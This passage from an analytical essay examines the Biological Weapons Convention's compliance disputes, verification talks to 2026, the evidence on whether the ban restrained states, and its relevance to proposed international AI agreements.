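Insects can cross the sea on the wind or in cargo, so their arrival proves very little about whether anyone released them. A prompt survey of the fields might have shown whether the infestation started under the flight path, much as Meselson's map connected the Sverdlovsk deaths to a military site. But nobody was responsible for making one under the procedure, and ten months had passed by the time the parties met. Both governments kept to their own versions of events. The meeting had at least given Cuba a hearing, and the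 matter went no further.

### Russia's complaint, 2022

Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia said its forces had captured documents from Ukrainian laboratories that the US Defence Department had funded. It accused Ukraine and the United States of developing biological weapons. The funding was real and public. Since the 1990s the United States had been paying to secure laboratories across the former Soviet Union, and under a 2005 agreement it helped Ukraine store pathogens safely and detect outbreaks.

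The dispute was therefore about purpose, which determines whether work is allowed under Article I. A collection of dangerous pathogens, military funding and samples sent abroad are as consistent with disease control in a country that inherited Soviet laboratories as with a weapons programme. Russia's evidence included an American patent for releasing mosquitoes from a drone, but Russia produced no weapon and no witness from inside a programme, the kinds of evidence that had exposed the Soviet and Iraqi programmes. The American explanation is much more plausible.

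Russia called the second consultative meeting in the treaty's history, and delegations from 89 countries attended it in Geneva in early September 2022. Kenneth Ward, who had argued in 2004 that the inspection protocol was doomed from the start, led the American side. The Americans claimed in a State Department release, carried by Ukrinform's *U.S., Ukraine debunk Russian lies about bio-labs*, that their presentations and Ukraine's had "strongly refuted" Russia's charges. Russia said its questions were still unanswered. The meeting worked by consensus, so the accuser and the accused both had to approve any finding, and its report recorded that there was none.

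Russia then complained to the Security Council under Article VI and proposed that the Council's fifteen members form a commission to investigate. Russia had once wanted the Council to be the only body that could authorise investigations. On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even without a veto.

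| Procedure | What it covers | Who decides | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultative meeting (Article V) | Any problem with the convention | All parties present, by consensus | Cuba 1997 and Russia 2022, no finding either time |
| Complaint to the Security Council (Article VI) | Any suspected breach | Nine of fifteen members, with no veto | Russia 2022, two votes in favour, three against, ten abstentions |
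| Secretary-General's mechanism (outside the convention) | Alleged use only | The Secretary-General, when a UN member reports an attack | Never used for biological weapons |

In both forums, governments judged the charge on material from the accuser and the accused, and no neutral party had gathered any facts. UN disarmament officials told the Security Council that year that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that they had no mandate or means to look for one. Abstaining was a natural response, and it did not endorse or reject the charge.

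The Ukrainian case shows that the lack of inspectors harms governments that keep their word, because they have no accepted way to prove it, though people usually discuss how it helps cheats. Inspectors could hardly have worked near the front, and they would not have satisfied Moscow, which had a war to justify, but they might have satisfied some of the ten states that abstained. The accusation has persisted since the vote. Russia now wants the yearly declarations to cover military biological work that a state carries out in other countries, and it pressed the idea again in August 2026. The request is reasonable in itself, since such work can alarm neighbouring countries, but other governments know that it stems from the accusation.

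### Verification returns to the agenda

Six weeks after that vote, with the war going on, the ninth review conference put verification back on the agenda, which no conference had managed since 2001. It set up the Working Group and gave it fifteen working days a year for four years. The group's seven subjects are compliance and verification, scientific cooperation, new science, openness, national laws, help for victims of an attack, and the convention's institutions and finances. The United States joined the consensus. In a statement preserved in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*, it regretted that the conference had not adopted every American proposal but called the outcome a step forward.

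The group has been drafting a package with three main parts:

- A scientific advisory body would follow developments in biology. All parties could send experts to its larger committee, and up to 25 independent specialists would write its reports.
- A cooperation scheme with its own fund would help poorer countries under Article X.
- A further working group, open to all parties, would study compliance and verification for about twenty days a year.

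The package does not include an inspection system, but if the parties adopt it at the 2027 review conference, the third item will give them a place to discuss verification until the next conference, due in 2032. CBW Events expects real negotiations to begin only after that, and estimates that any new organisation would start work a decade or more after negotiations begin. Inspections would therefore be unlikely before the 2040s, about seventy years after the treaty took effect.

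Some of the delay has technical reasons. Nobody has thoroughly examined the science of checking compliance since the government experts reported on their 21 measures in 1993, when gene sequencing was slow and expensive. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can compare what goes into a plant with what comes out, but this seldom works for organisms because they multiply and die. Delegates also disagree about how much confidence would be enough. Unlike the number of training courses, confidence in compliance doesn't grow in proportion to the money spent on it.

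Estimates put the cost of the whole package at two or three times the current budget, which is still a modest sum because the budget is so small. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, complained of a "complete imbalance" between the danger and what governments were willing to spend on it.

### What the governments still dispute

The 2022 conference asked for "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures". It included the word "possible" to avoid prejudging the result, and governments have argued about it ever since. Some maintain that voluntary verification is not verification at all. Others accept that a binding core is necessary but want to try looser measures around it. China's arms control paper of November 2025 calls for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, and Russia and Iran say they want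 one too. The United States, which rejected the last binding text in 2001, queried the phrase "legally-binding" in August 2026.

They also disagree about the scope of verification. In February 2026 the American delegation proposed that the new group look only at Articles I and II, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing stocks. Many delegations resisted. Some pointed out that other articles also forbid things, such as helping another state to arm. Others wanted to include Article X, so that verification would cover rich countries' records in sharing technology as well as poor countries' laboratories. In August the Dutch facilitator found wording based on Article I that settled almost all the disputed lines.

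Technology transfers are harder to agree on. Importing countries still want a way to challenge refused export licences, as they did in the protocol talks. Economic sanctions are part of the same dispute. The chair, Frederico Meyer, is Brazil's ambassador and served on its delegation in the last stages of the protocol talks. In August 2026 he took sanctions out of the main debate and asked India, later joined by Norway, to look for a compromise. The two countries described the area of possible agreement as "very slim". The facilitators rewrote one paragraph on restrictions to recall what earlier review conferences had said, and by the end of the week delegates had accepted it, though part of it remained open.

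Some parties also want every later decision, on science as well as verification, to require consensus. Others answer that this gives each state a veto, and CBW Events observes that the strongest defenders of consensus include the governments that have recently used it to block decisions. Consensus also stopped the other negotiators from carrying on without the United States in 2001. Meyer adopted a Canadian suggestion to drop ordinary amendments that only one delegation supported, but the final report still needs every party's agreement.

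According to CBW Events, a large majority broadly supports the package, and Iran and Russia are the two delegations that have objected in recent sessions. Iran objects mostly on substance. It wants equal treatment for all seven subjects, which in practice protects Article X, and it weakened the results of the last two review conferences by withholding consensus. It has also argued that any new technology with a significant chemical element belongs under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Guthrie replies that if chemical experts reasoned the same way about biological elements, neither treaty would cover work that combined the two sciences.

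Russia's objections are more often procedural. In December 2024, a plan to adopt the science and cooperation bodies early, at a special conference in 2025, had wide support until Russia gave its own interpretation of the group's mandate on the second-to-last evening. A year later, Russia spoke more often than anyone else as the group worked through a 29-page draft, at one point covering about a page and a half in a day. Guthrie could not tell whether the Russians were being careful or deliberately using up time. Ministers from the two countries met a week before the August 2026 session and announced that they would cooperate more closely in several forums, including the convention.

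The United States has also raised objections. In August it was the only state to refuse a compromise on how the science body should represent regions and sexes, and the only one to oppose letting donors that are not parties, such as the European Union, pay into the cooperation fund. In 2022 it supported guidelines for scientists named after the Chinese city of Tianjin, but it now wants the reference to them deleted. These issues are minor compared with inspections, but because the report needs consensus, even a small objection can hold up the whole text.

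### The American proposal for an AI system

Between two of these sessions, in September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Nobody in Geneva seems to have expected the offer, and Trump did not explain how the system would work.

Supporters of the treaty were inclined to accept his offer. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the announcement a meaningful opportunity for those who want to strengthen the convention. In *Statement on Biological Weapons*, written for the General Assembly's disarmament committee, Lentzos (2025) welcomed the chance to modernise the treaty but wanted governments to use it in a way that built confidence and cooperation. In the same committee on 22 October, the United States (2025) described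 the president's speech as a wake-up call and promised to strengthen the convention with modern tools.

The fullest public presentation so far came at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, the day the parties' own meeting opened and closed. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, gave the main speech, and officials from the health, energy and defence departments also spoke. The topics listed on the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), included how AI could help and "What exactly is AI?", which suggests that the organisers were not there to present a finished design. The title of one attendee's blog post, The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed*, suggests that he was disappointed. Guthrie thought that many aspects were unresolved, but he took the presence of such a senior official as a sign of political interest. His detailed reports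 on the February and August 2026 sessions mention no American text on such a system.

Software could translate the yearly declarations, compare each with the previous year's and flag any laboratory that appears in scientific papers but not on the form. It could also look for mismatches in trade data, the method that exposed Iraq's false account in 1995. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can usefully help collect, compare and interpret information but cannot supply a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to.

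Even the modest version needs political decisions. The support unit has no mandate to analyse declarations, by hand or by machine. In August 2025 some delegations objected to any use of open sources, which range from scientific journals to commercial satellite pictures. CBW Events adds that a shared system might leak any secret intelligence used to train it, and that its users often could not see how it had reached a conclusion. But a system trained only on public information would miss most of what intelligence agencies know. If it were trained on American secrets, other governments could not check its accusations, and after the Ukrainian dispute few would accept them unchecked.

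Screening many facilities brings back the problem of false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program screens 20,000 biological facilities, of which five are doing weapons work. It flags four of the five and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest. That produces about 200 false alarms, so only roughly 2 per cent of its warnings are right. The list would help an analyst with time to look into 200 sites, but it would be too unreliable to justify a diplomatic accusation. Without a right to visit the flagged sites, the parties would again have to ask the owners what the sites were for.

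### The December deadline

The Working Group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026 (United Nations, *Session Program*). The parties' yearly meeting follows on 14–16 December and is due to set dates for the 2027 review conference. About half of the draft report had provisional agreement in December 2025. By the end of August 2026, 93.5 per cent did, according to a calculation by the support unit reported in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

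That percentage somewhat overstates the negotiators' progress. It includes text that delegates have accepted only in informal talks, and on the first day of the August session several delegations declined to confirm wording that their own colleagues had agreed informally. Meyer asked what the point was of sending people to such talks. Even the text accepted in formal session is provisional until the group adopts the whole report. The percentage also measures only the length of the agreed text. Meyer had set aside the role of consensus, the powers of the yearly meeting, and sanctions because they were the most divisive subjects, and a few lines on any of them could still prevent agreement on the rest.

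There are still reasons to expect a deal. Negotiators tend to save their concessions for the last days, and on verification Iran and Russia would be agreeing only to a forum for more talks, where they would still have a say. Both have complained for years that nobody would discuss a binding system, and Guthrie remarks that it would be odd for them to block the group meant to discuss one.

On his last working day in Geneva, Bencini said he was still optimistic but warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Many governments would be unwilling to pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have begun to ask whether they should work through the Geneva Protocol of 1925 instead. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so nobody could hold up progress on investigations to get more technical aid. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so a government could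 secretly build an arsenal without breaking it.

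## Has the ban restrained states?

In August 2026, while the Working Group's report was still unfinished, Richard Guthrie gave a more positive account of the treaty's record in CBW Events. He wrote that biological weapons had not become widespread, though many commentators had feared they would, and that the convention had had "a major part to play" in this.

His argument contains three claims that need separate evidence: the treaty has survived for half a century, few states have biological weapons as far as anyone can tell, and the treaty is the reason so few have them. The third is much harder to support, because several other things could have produced the same result.

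### Counting weapons programmes

W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University made one of the fullest counts of biological weapons programmes in *A Century of Biological-Weapons Programs (1915-2015)* (2017). He concludes that 23 states had, probably had or possibly had a programme in that period, and that three others considered one but decided against it. He also lists 18 states that never had one, presumably because somebody had suspected them of it, since otherwise the list would include most of the world's states.

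Only the United States and the Soviet Union learned to kill with biological weapons on a scale comparable with nuclear weapons. Most other biological weapons programmes were small and unsophisticated, and many were short-lived. The number of programmes running at the same time rose from none in 1920 to a peak of possibly eight in 1990.

By this count, more states were working on biological weapons in 1990, fifteen years after the convention came into force, than at any time before the ban, including the Second World War. There were far more independent states by then, and eight would have been only about one in twenty of the United Nations' members. Still, the peak in 1990 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the treaty quickly reduced the number of programmes.

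Some of the largest programmes had ended before the treaty took effect. Britain gave up its offensive work in the 1950s. NTI's *United States Biological Overview* notes that the United States was already complying when it ratified.

These counts could be too low or too high, because governments hide programmes but also accuse one another of programmes that don't exist. In 2004, for example, American agencies scaled back a claim about Cuba. The counts also depend on what qualifies as a programme. Rhodesia's effort in the late 1970s, which may have had one scientist and perhaps a technician, counts as one programme, and so does the Soviet effort, which had tens of thousands of staff.

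Historians know more about the use of biological weapons than about who possesses them. Even so, Carus (2015), in *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, warns that some reported attacks never happened or rest on poor evidence. A presentation by the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021) describes substantial Japanese attacks on China in the Second World War and "very limited known use since 1945". The Center found no public reports that any country still had a large programme, but added that the United States could not confirm that past illegal programmes had ended.

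### What the American government alleges

The American government goes further in the compliance report it publishes most years. The State Department (2025) defines a biological warfare programme as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to acquire or keep agents for possible use as weapons. Research for that purpose can qualify, even without a stockpile. In the report, which covers 2024, the department expresses different degrees of confidence about four countries.

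| Country | American finding | Main grounds given in public |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The United States "assesses" that it maintains an offensive programme and is violating Articles I and II | No full account of the Soviet programme; military sites missing from its yearly returns; rebuilding at a former weapons institute |
| North Korea | The United States "assesses" that it has an offensive programme and is violating Articles I and II | Ability to produce and genetically modify agents; one return, in 1990, declaring nothing |
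| Iran | Its activities "raise concerns" under Article I, and it has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Dual-use research at institutions linked to the armed forces; two incomplete returns since 2011 |
| China | Its past activities raise concerns under Article I, and there is too little information to say whether it eliminated an old programme | Military research on toxins; two former production sites it has never declared |

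Intelligence agencies use "assesses" to mark a judgement. The report gives no probabilities for its judgements and leaves further information to a classified version.

The United States says Iran could turn lawful research to weapons if its leaders asked, but does not know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option open. American officials also find it difficult to tell some of Iran's permitted work from prohibited work. The United States is more definite about China's past than its present. It believes China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would mean China was in breach for several years after joining in 1984. China has filed a return every year since 1989 without acknowledging any such programme.

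The State Department's most serious conclusion is that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and can now produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. Most of the department's evidence concerns secrecy. Russia has never declared any of its military biological sites, and it has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. Russia is also spending millions of dollars on the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute at Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, where Soviet scientists once worked on turning viruses into weapons.

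Independent evidence about that site came in October 2024, when the *Washington Post* published commercial satellite images showing about ten new buildings there, several with features typical of laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens. The images confirm that Russia is expanding the institute, but they cannot show what the buildings are for, because defensive research is lawful and also needs such laboratories.

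Russia denies the American charges. In 2021 Maria Zakharova, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, dismissed that year's State Department compliance report as "information noise" and complained that it lacked conclusive evidence, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* had made a similar complaint about the evidence in the 2020 report, though it focused on nuclear agreements.

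Russian officials also respond with their own accusations. In September 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that the United States and Ukraine had still not answered Russia's questions about laboratories in Ukraine, according to *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The article adds that Tulsi Gabbard, the departing head of American national intelligence, had published material in June about some 40 American biological laboratories in Ukraine that studied pathogens. Even if that description is right, it does not show that anyone was making weapons there.

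Suspicion of Russia is better founded than suspicion of the other three, because Yeltsin admitted to the earlier programme and outsiders never got into the military laboratories. But the public evidence does not prove that Russia has an offensive programme today. The case against North Korea concerns its capabilities, and most of the evidence of what it has done is secret.

One response to this uncertainty is to rate risk instead of judging guilt. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, treats hostile intent as practically impossible to prove. It proposes that assessors place each facility in one of four risk tiers, based on its technical risks, management, negligence and openness. This might be easier to apply to Iran than the present test, and less insulting. But a disciplined weapons laboratory could have excellent safety records and attentive managers. It would then lose marks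 mainly for secrecy, as would a drug company protecting its products.

### The taboo

Many scholars attribute the scarcity of these weapons to a taboo. Much of the literature starts from Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), which argues that the physical effects of gas cannot explain why people single it out, since ordinary shells also kill horribly. Price traces the stigma through political history from the 1899 Hague declaration against gas shells, made before armies had used such shells in war. In a 2014 *International Affairs* article on the origins of the norm, Catherine Jefferson gives more weight to an aversion to poison far older than modern weapons.

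If a taboo restrains governments, they can be expected to hide any work on biological weapons, deny it when accused, and treat an accusation as damaging. Governments have consistently behaved this way. None has openly claimed a right to biological weapons since the convention took effect. The Soviet, Iraqi and South African governments all hid their programs, and Russia's accusations about Ukrainian laboratories would be pointless if the charge carried no shame.

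Secrecy is ambiguous evidence, however. A government may hide a weapon because it fears disgrace, but also because it wants to surprise an enemy, avoid sanctions or keep rivals from preparing defences. The Soviet General Staff seems to have valued surprise. Even if shame did help to make these programmes secret, it did not prevent them. The Soviet leadership approved the expansion of its programme at almost the same time as it agreed to call such weapons repugnant to the conscience of mankind.

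Michelle Bentley makes a different criticism in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2016). She argues that although governments feel bound by the taboo, politicians also exploit it for their own ends. In her view, President Obama's focus on chemical weapons distorted the response to a war in which conventional arms caused most of the deaths. Politicians could exploit accusations about biological weapons in the same way, since these are easy to make when nobody can check them.

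A taboo might have its greatest effect on governments that never consider the weapons, but this is nearly impossible to document because there are no records of discussions that never took place. Eukaryote Writes Blog, in a series on why states so rarely use biological weapons, argues that norms depend less on a weapon's actual advantages and drawbacks than on what people believe them to be. It adds that neither scholars nor military planners seem to have examined those advantages and drawbacks in detail, which is equally consistent with a taboo and with a lack of interest.

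The taboo is also older than the convention. The Geneva Protocol condemned bacteriological warfare in 1925, though the Japanese army later used disease against China anyway. Revulsion seems to have grown since then, and the convention may have strengthened it by removing the legal excuse for keeping a stockpile. But the taboo helped to produce the convention, so if the taboo explains most of the restraint, the convention's contribution is limited to however much it strengthened the taboo.

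### Low military value

Perhaps governments simply don't want these weapons. If so, we would expect countries with nuclear weapons or strong conventional forces to lose interest first, and weaker countries to be the most tempted.

The Western record fits well with the view that states gave up biological weapons because they saw little use for them. The United States, Britain and France all had nuclear weapons by the time they gave up biological ones for good, and in staff papers from 1969, American officials argued mainly about how useful biological weapons were. But almost no other government has published its deliberations about whether they were worth having, so historians have to guess how most governments judged their value.

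Other countries do not fit the pattern. The Soviet Union had a vast nuclear arsenal and built the largest biological programme in history. South Africa was building nuclear bombs while it ran Project Coast. Three of the four countries in the current American report, Russia, China and North Korea, have nuclear weapons. If the American suspicions are right, having nuclear weapons does not reliably end a state's interest in biological ones, and the idea that biological weapons are mainly a poor country's substitute for the atomic bomb looks weak.

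Erath (2026) writes in *Time To Fund the OPCW* that chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993, despite a general view that they have little military utility. So a poor reputation among military planners does not by itself keep a weapon out of use. Its use depends on whether it suits a particular job. Gas can drive people out of a neighbourhood within minutes, which disease cannot do, so a commander fighting for a town has some use for chemical weapons and almost none for biological ones.

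This explains the rarity of biological attacks on the battlefield better than it explains the secret programmes. Several governments thought biological weapons valuable enough to justify large costs and serious risks. They may have been wrong, but a treaty also has to restrain governments that overestimate a weapon's value.

### Practical difficulty

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that biological weapons are much harder to develop than people assume. The work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down, so equipment and published papers are not enough. Teams need time, stable management and free communication to build this knowledge. A state that has to hide its programme tends to split up its scientists and restrict what they may tell one another, which makes the knowledge harder to build.

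If she is right, many attempts should fail or produce little, and large, well-funded programmes should do much better than small, covert ones. Carus's findings and the modest results in Iraq and South Africa match this.

The difficulty of making biological weapons mainly explains why the governments that tried achieved so little. It cannot explain why the most capable countries abstain, since Germany, Japan, Sweden and many others have excellent biologists and large industries, and could presumably have succeeded if they had tried.

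The convention may have hindered weapons programmes indirectly, because outlawing the weapons gave programmes another reason to hide. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that hiding makes them less productive. This argument has limits, since the Soviet programme was both highly secret and enormous. A rich state with closed cities and obedient institutes could withstand the inefficiencies that crippled smaller programmes.

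If the difficulty of developing biological weapons is an important restraint, that restraint may be weakening. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, argues that advanced biology is spreading to universities, start-ups and contract laboratories and lowering the barriers to participation. Better tools do not automatically supply experienced teams, so the change may be slower than he fears. But if the barriers do fall, the scarcity of past programmes would be a poor guide to the future, even with the treaty unchanged.

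### Fear of retaliation

A government might also hold back because its victim could retaliate, possibly with nuclear weapons. That threat should discourage open attacks on powerful enemies, but it should have much less effect on attacks that the perpetrator can deny or against victims who cannot retaliate.

Iraq is the usual example. In January 1991 it had bombs and warheads filled with biological agents, but it did not use them, even as a much stronger coalition drove its army out of Kuwait. Before the war, the American secretary of state, James Baker, had warned of severe consequences if Iraq used such weapons, and Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that they had taken this as a nuclear threat. They had a motive to say so, because it made their restraint look calculated and their defeat less humiliating. Iraq may also have held back because the weapons might have worked badly. Still,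 fear of nuclear retaliation is a credible explanation, whereas the convention is an implausible one because Iraq had not yet ratified it.

The killing of individuals also fits the explanation. The Atlantic Council's *Promote the antidote* reports that European governments confirmed in February 2026 that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, was assassinated with epibatidine, a nerve poison from a South American frog. The Atlantic Council calls this state-sponsored toxin warfare, while Moscow denies killing him. The convention covers toxins, so if the attribution is correct, Russia broke the ban in one of its own prisons, where no foreign army was going to retaliate.

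A victim can retaliate only if it knows that it was attacked and by whom. The Nautilus Institute's *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* warns that a government could mistake a natural outbreak for an attack, or that an attacker could use an outbreak as cover. That mistake could start a nuclear war, and such cover would make deterrence useless.

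Deterrence discourages the use of biological weapons, but a state that fears retaliation may still build an arsenal and keep it in reserve, as Iraq did. Deterrence therefore explains some of the absence of biological warfare since 1945, but very little of why states would forgo the weapons altogether, as the convention requires.

### Cheating that nobody has found

Finally, states may have shown less restraint than the record suggests. If so, later discoveries should keep raising the count of programmes for earlier years, as they have so far. Yeltsin admitted the Soviet programme in 1992, twenty-one years after the decision to expand it. Iraq's first admission also came twenty-one years after its first decision to pursue biological weapons, and Project Coast became public about sixteen years after it began. If those intervals are typical, a programme that started in 2010 might still be secret.

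All three exposures also followed a political upheaval. The Soviet Union collapsed, Iraq lost a war and apartheid ended. The countries under most suspicion, Russia, North Korea, China and Iran, have not been through anything similar that would open their archives, so outsiders would expect to learn least about them.

The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive programme in 1984, five years before Pasechnik defected (State Department, 2020). The accusation was correct, although the United States did not know how large the programme was. Small programmes are easier to miss, as South Africa's shows. Outsiders therefore seem more likely to have missed several small programmes than another one on the Soviet scale.

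Some governments may also prepare for biological warfare without clearly breaking the treaty. Giordano points out that vaccine platforms and other equipment built for legitimate reasons can make a weapon quicker to develop, and that countries whose defensive research and industry are closely connected may prefer rules that use strong language but require little openness. Such a state would not appear in a count of programmes. Iran may be one, according to the American description, and in principle any country with a modern pharmaceutical industry could be too.

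### Chemical weapons, a ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors, so it offers a rough comparison with the biological treaty, which has none. States have broken it repeatedly. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that in April 2022 the American government named Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria as failing to uphold their commitments. That is twice as many states as the government now accuses of violating the biological treaty. The comparison does not show that inspections make a treaty weaker, because inspectors find breaches that would otherwise stay hidden, and chemical weapons are more useful in the kinds of war that governments have recently fought.

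Syria is the worst case. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in the autumn of 2013, after the sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all of which had left the country by mid-2014 for destruction under international supervision. Yet chlorine attacks began in the spring of 2014, and in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Syria had therefore kept either some of its sarin or the means to make more, though it denied both.

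The inspectors did not prevent these attacks, but they did several things that the biological treaty has no means of doing. They oversaw the removal of an arsenal that could have killed far more people than the later attacks did. Most of those attacks used chlorine, a common industrial chemical much less deadly than sarin, perhaps because the government no longer had enough of anything deadlier. The inspectors also kept finding gaps in Syria's declarations and never certified them as complete.

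International investigators could establish facts even when Syria and its allies disputed them. In October 2017, investigators from the United Nations and the chemical weapons organisation blamed the Syrian government for the chemical attack at Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate the next month, but the organisation's members voted in 2018 to let its own staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The members could do this because the chemical treaty allows decisions by a two-thirds majority. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities admitted inspectors to look for what it had hidden, and the organisation already had the files, laboratories and trained staff for the work.

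Elsewhere the inspectors verified the destruction of the world's declared chemical stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, with the last American munitions destroyed in 2023. Russia had declared the largest stockpile, and the organisation confirmed its destruction in 2017. Five months later somebody used a Soviet-designed nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. The inspectors had confirmed the destruction only of the weapons Russia declared, so they could not rule out that it had others.

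An inspected ban also needs money every year. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The biological convention costs so little that a similar cut would hardly change what anyone knows about compliance.

### How much credit the convention deserves

The timing of the known programmes suggests that the convention did little directly to restrain states. The number of programmes rose to a peak in 1990 while the convention was in force, then apparently fell. The convention gained no new powers in that time, so it cannot explain both changes. The collapse of the Soviet Union, Iraq's defeat and the end of apartheid explain the fall much better. The convention helped a little in the Soviet case, because Britain and the United States could protest that Moscow had broken a promise, and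 Yeltsin could say he was returning to compliance.

American policy in the 1980s is better evidence of restraint. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological programme, and in 1987 it resumed producing chemical weapons after an eighteen-year pause, since no treaty yet barred it from possessing them. It did not return to biological weapons, which the convention banned, even though it believed its main rival was cheating. The ban was not the only difference between the two cases, because the armed forces had always seen more use for chemical weapons. But any official who wanted to revive the biological programme would have had to propose withdrawing from the convention or secretly violating it, and either would have been much harder than asking Congress to fund chemical weapons.

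Other parties behaved similarly after 1992, when they learned that one of the treaty's three depositaries had broken it on a huge scale for seventeen years. None withdrew, and there is no good public evidence that any started a weapons programme in response. Their restraint evidently did not depend on confidence that everyone else was complying. It probably owed more to their seeing little need for biological weapons than to the treaty. Governments that thought such an arsenal essential to their safety would hardly have reacted so calmly to the news that Russia had inherited one.

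The convention therefore seems to have restrained mainly governments that were indifferent to biological weapons or only mildly tempted by them, which is most governments. It turned decisions that the United States and Britain had made for their own reasons into obligations that later governments would have been embarrassed to reverse, and it gave countries without a programme another reason not to start one. It also led violators to keep their programmes secret, which reduced the weapons' deterrent value and probably made the science worse. It is not known to have stopped any government that had decided it wanted biological weapons. Such a case would be hard to discover, since a government that dropped the idea because of the treaty would have little reason to reveal that it had considered it.

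## The convention in the argument over AI agreements, 2023–2026

Among people who want governments to limit AI, some cite the convention as proof that enemies can agree to ban a dangerous technology, and others cite it as proof that a ban fails when nobody can check compliance. Governments have begun to reach understandings on AI, but they have promised much less in these than in the convention, and none of these understandings gives one government a way to check on another.

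### The argument that a treaty needs inspectors

In November 2023, more than twenty governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They acknowledged that people might misuse advanced AI, or that it might act in ways its developers did not intend. They agreed that international cooperation was the best way to deal with these risks, but did not agree on any limits.

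In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues sought lessons for an AI agreement by comparing the Biological Weapons Convention with four other arrangements: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the American–Russian START treaties on nuclear arms, the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. For each they described its purpose, powers, governance and a case of suspected cheating. They concluded that inspection powers had been vital to the nuclear and chemical bodies, that the lack of verification had undermined the biological convention, and that any AI agreement would probably need effective verification because AI could be so valuable to states.

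Their main evidence against the convention is the Soviet programme, which they say went undetected because the treaty relied on self-reporting. That is only partly right. The American government had publicly accused the Soviet Union by 1984, but it had no way to confirm its suspicion to the satisfaction of other governments.

The Iranian case in the same paper shows what such a procedure can add. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before the inspectors had found it. The inspectors then investigated and found Iran in violation, and their agency reported the country to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. By contrast, Pasechnik's defection led only to private protests and a few guided site visits under the biological convention.

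The other cases are less encouraging. Syria kept using chemical weapons after accepting inspectors. Russia halted American inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, though both Russia and the United States said they would still respect the limits on warheads. From then until the treaty expired in February 2026, each government relied on the other's word and its own intelligence. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that losing inspections made compliance harder to confirm. A government that negotiates inspections into an AI treaty therefore cannot count on keeping them if relations break down.

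Five cases are also too few to show that verification is essential. The arrangements cover technologies of very different military value, and that difference may explain as much about who cheated as the inspections do. The paper better supports the narrower claim that verification helps governments act on a suspicion they already have.

Wasil and colleagues also suggest attracting members by sharing the benefits of AI, much as the nuclear and chemical bodies support peaceful work in their fields. Article X of the biological convention contains a similar promise, and since the 1990s some governments have refused to advance verification until they got more under that article. An AI treaty that offered technology in exchange for membership could face the same problem.

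### Whether an "AI weapon" can be defined

An earlier essay on an online forum had also looked to arms control for lessons about AI. Its author doubted that governments would ever adopt a complete ban like the convention's, because "AI weapon" is so hard to define. A reader replied that a system designed to find and destroy targets by itself is a clear example, and that separating it from civilian software need not be harder than separating biological weapons from civilian biology.

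The Biological Weapons Convention deals with dual use by banning agents and equipment according to their purpose. An AI treaty could do the same for weapons, but outsiders would have to judge intentions, as they do under the convention.

A test of purpose would be less useful against the other danger named in the Bletchley Declaration, that a system may act in ways its developers did not intend. A company could train such a system for entirely peaceful reasons and so comply with a rule modelled on Article I, even if the result was what the treaty was meant to prevent. To cover this danger, a treaty would have to limit what developers build or how they test it, whatever their motives, and the convention offers no precedent for that.

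### Red lines and the Soviet objection

In 2025 and 2026, campaigners for AI "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no government or company should allow, presented the convention as an encouraging example. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated and ratified it during the Cold War, when each regarded the other as a mortal threat. The campaigners argue that distrust between Washington and Beijing is therefore no reason to think an AI agreement is impossible.

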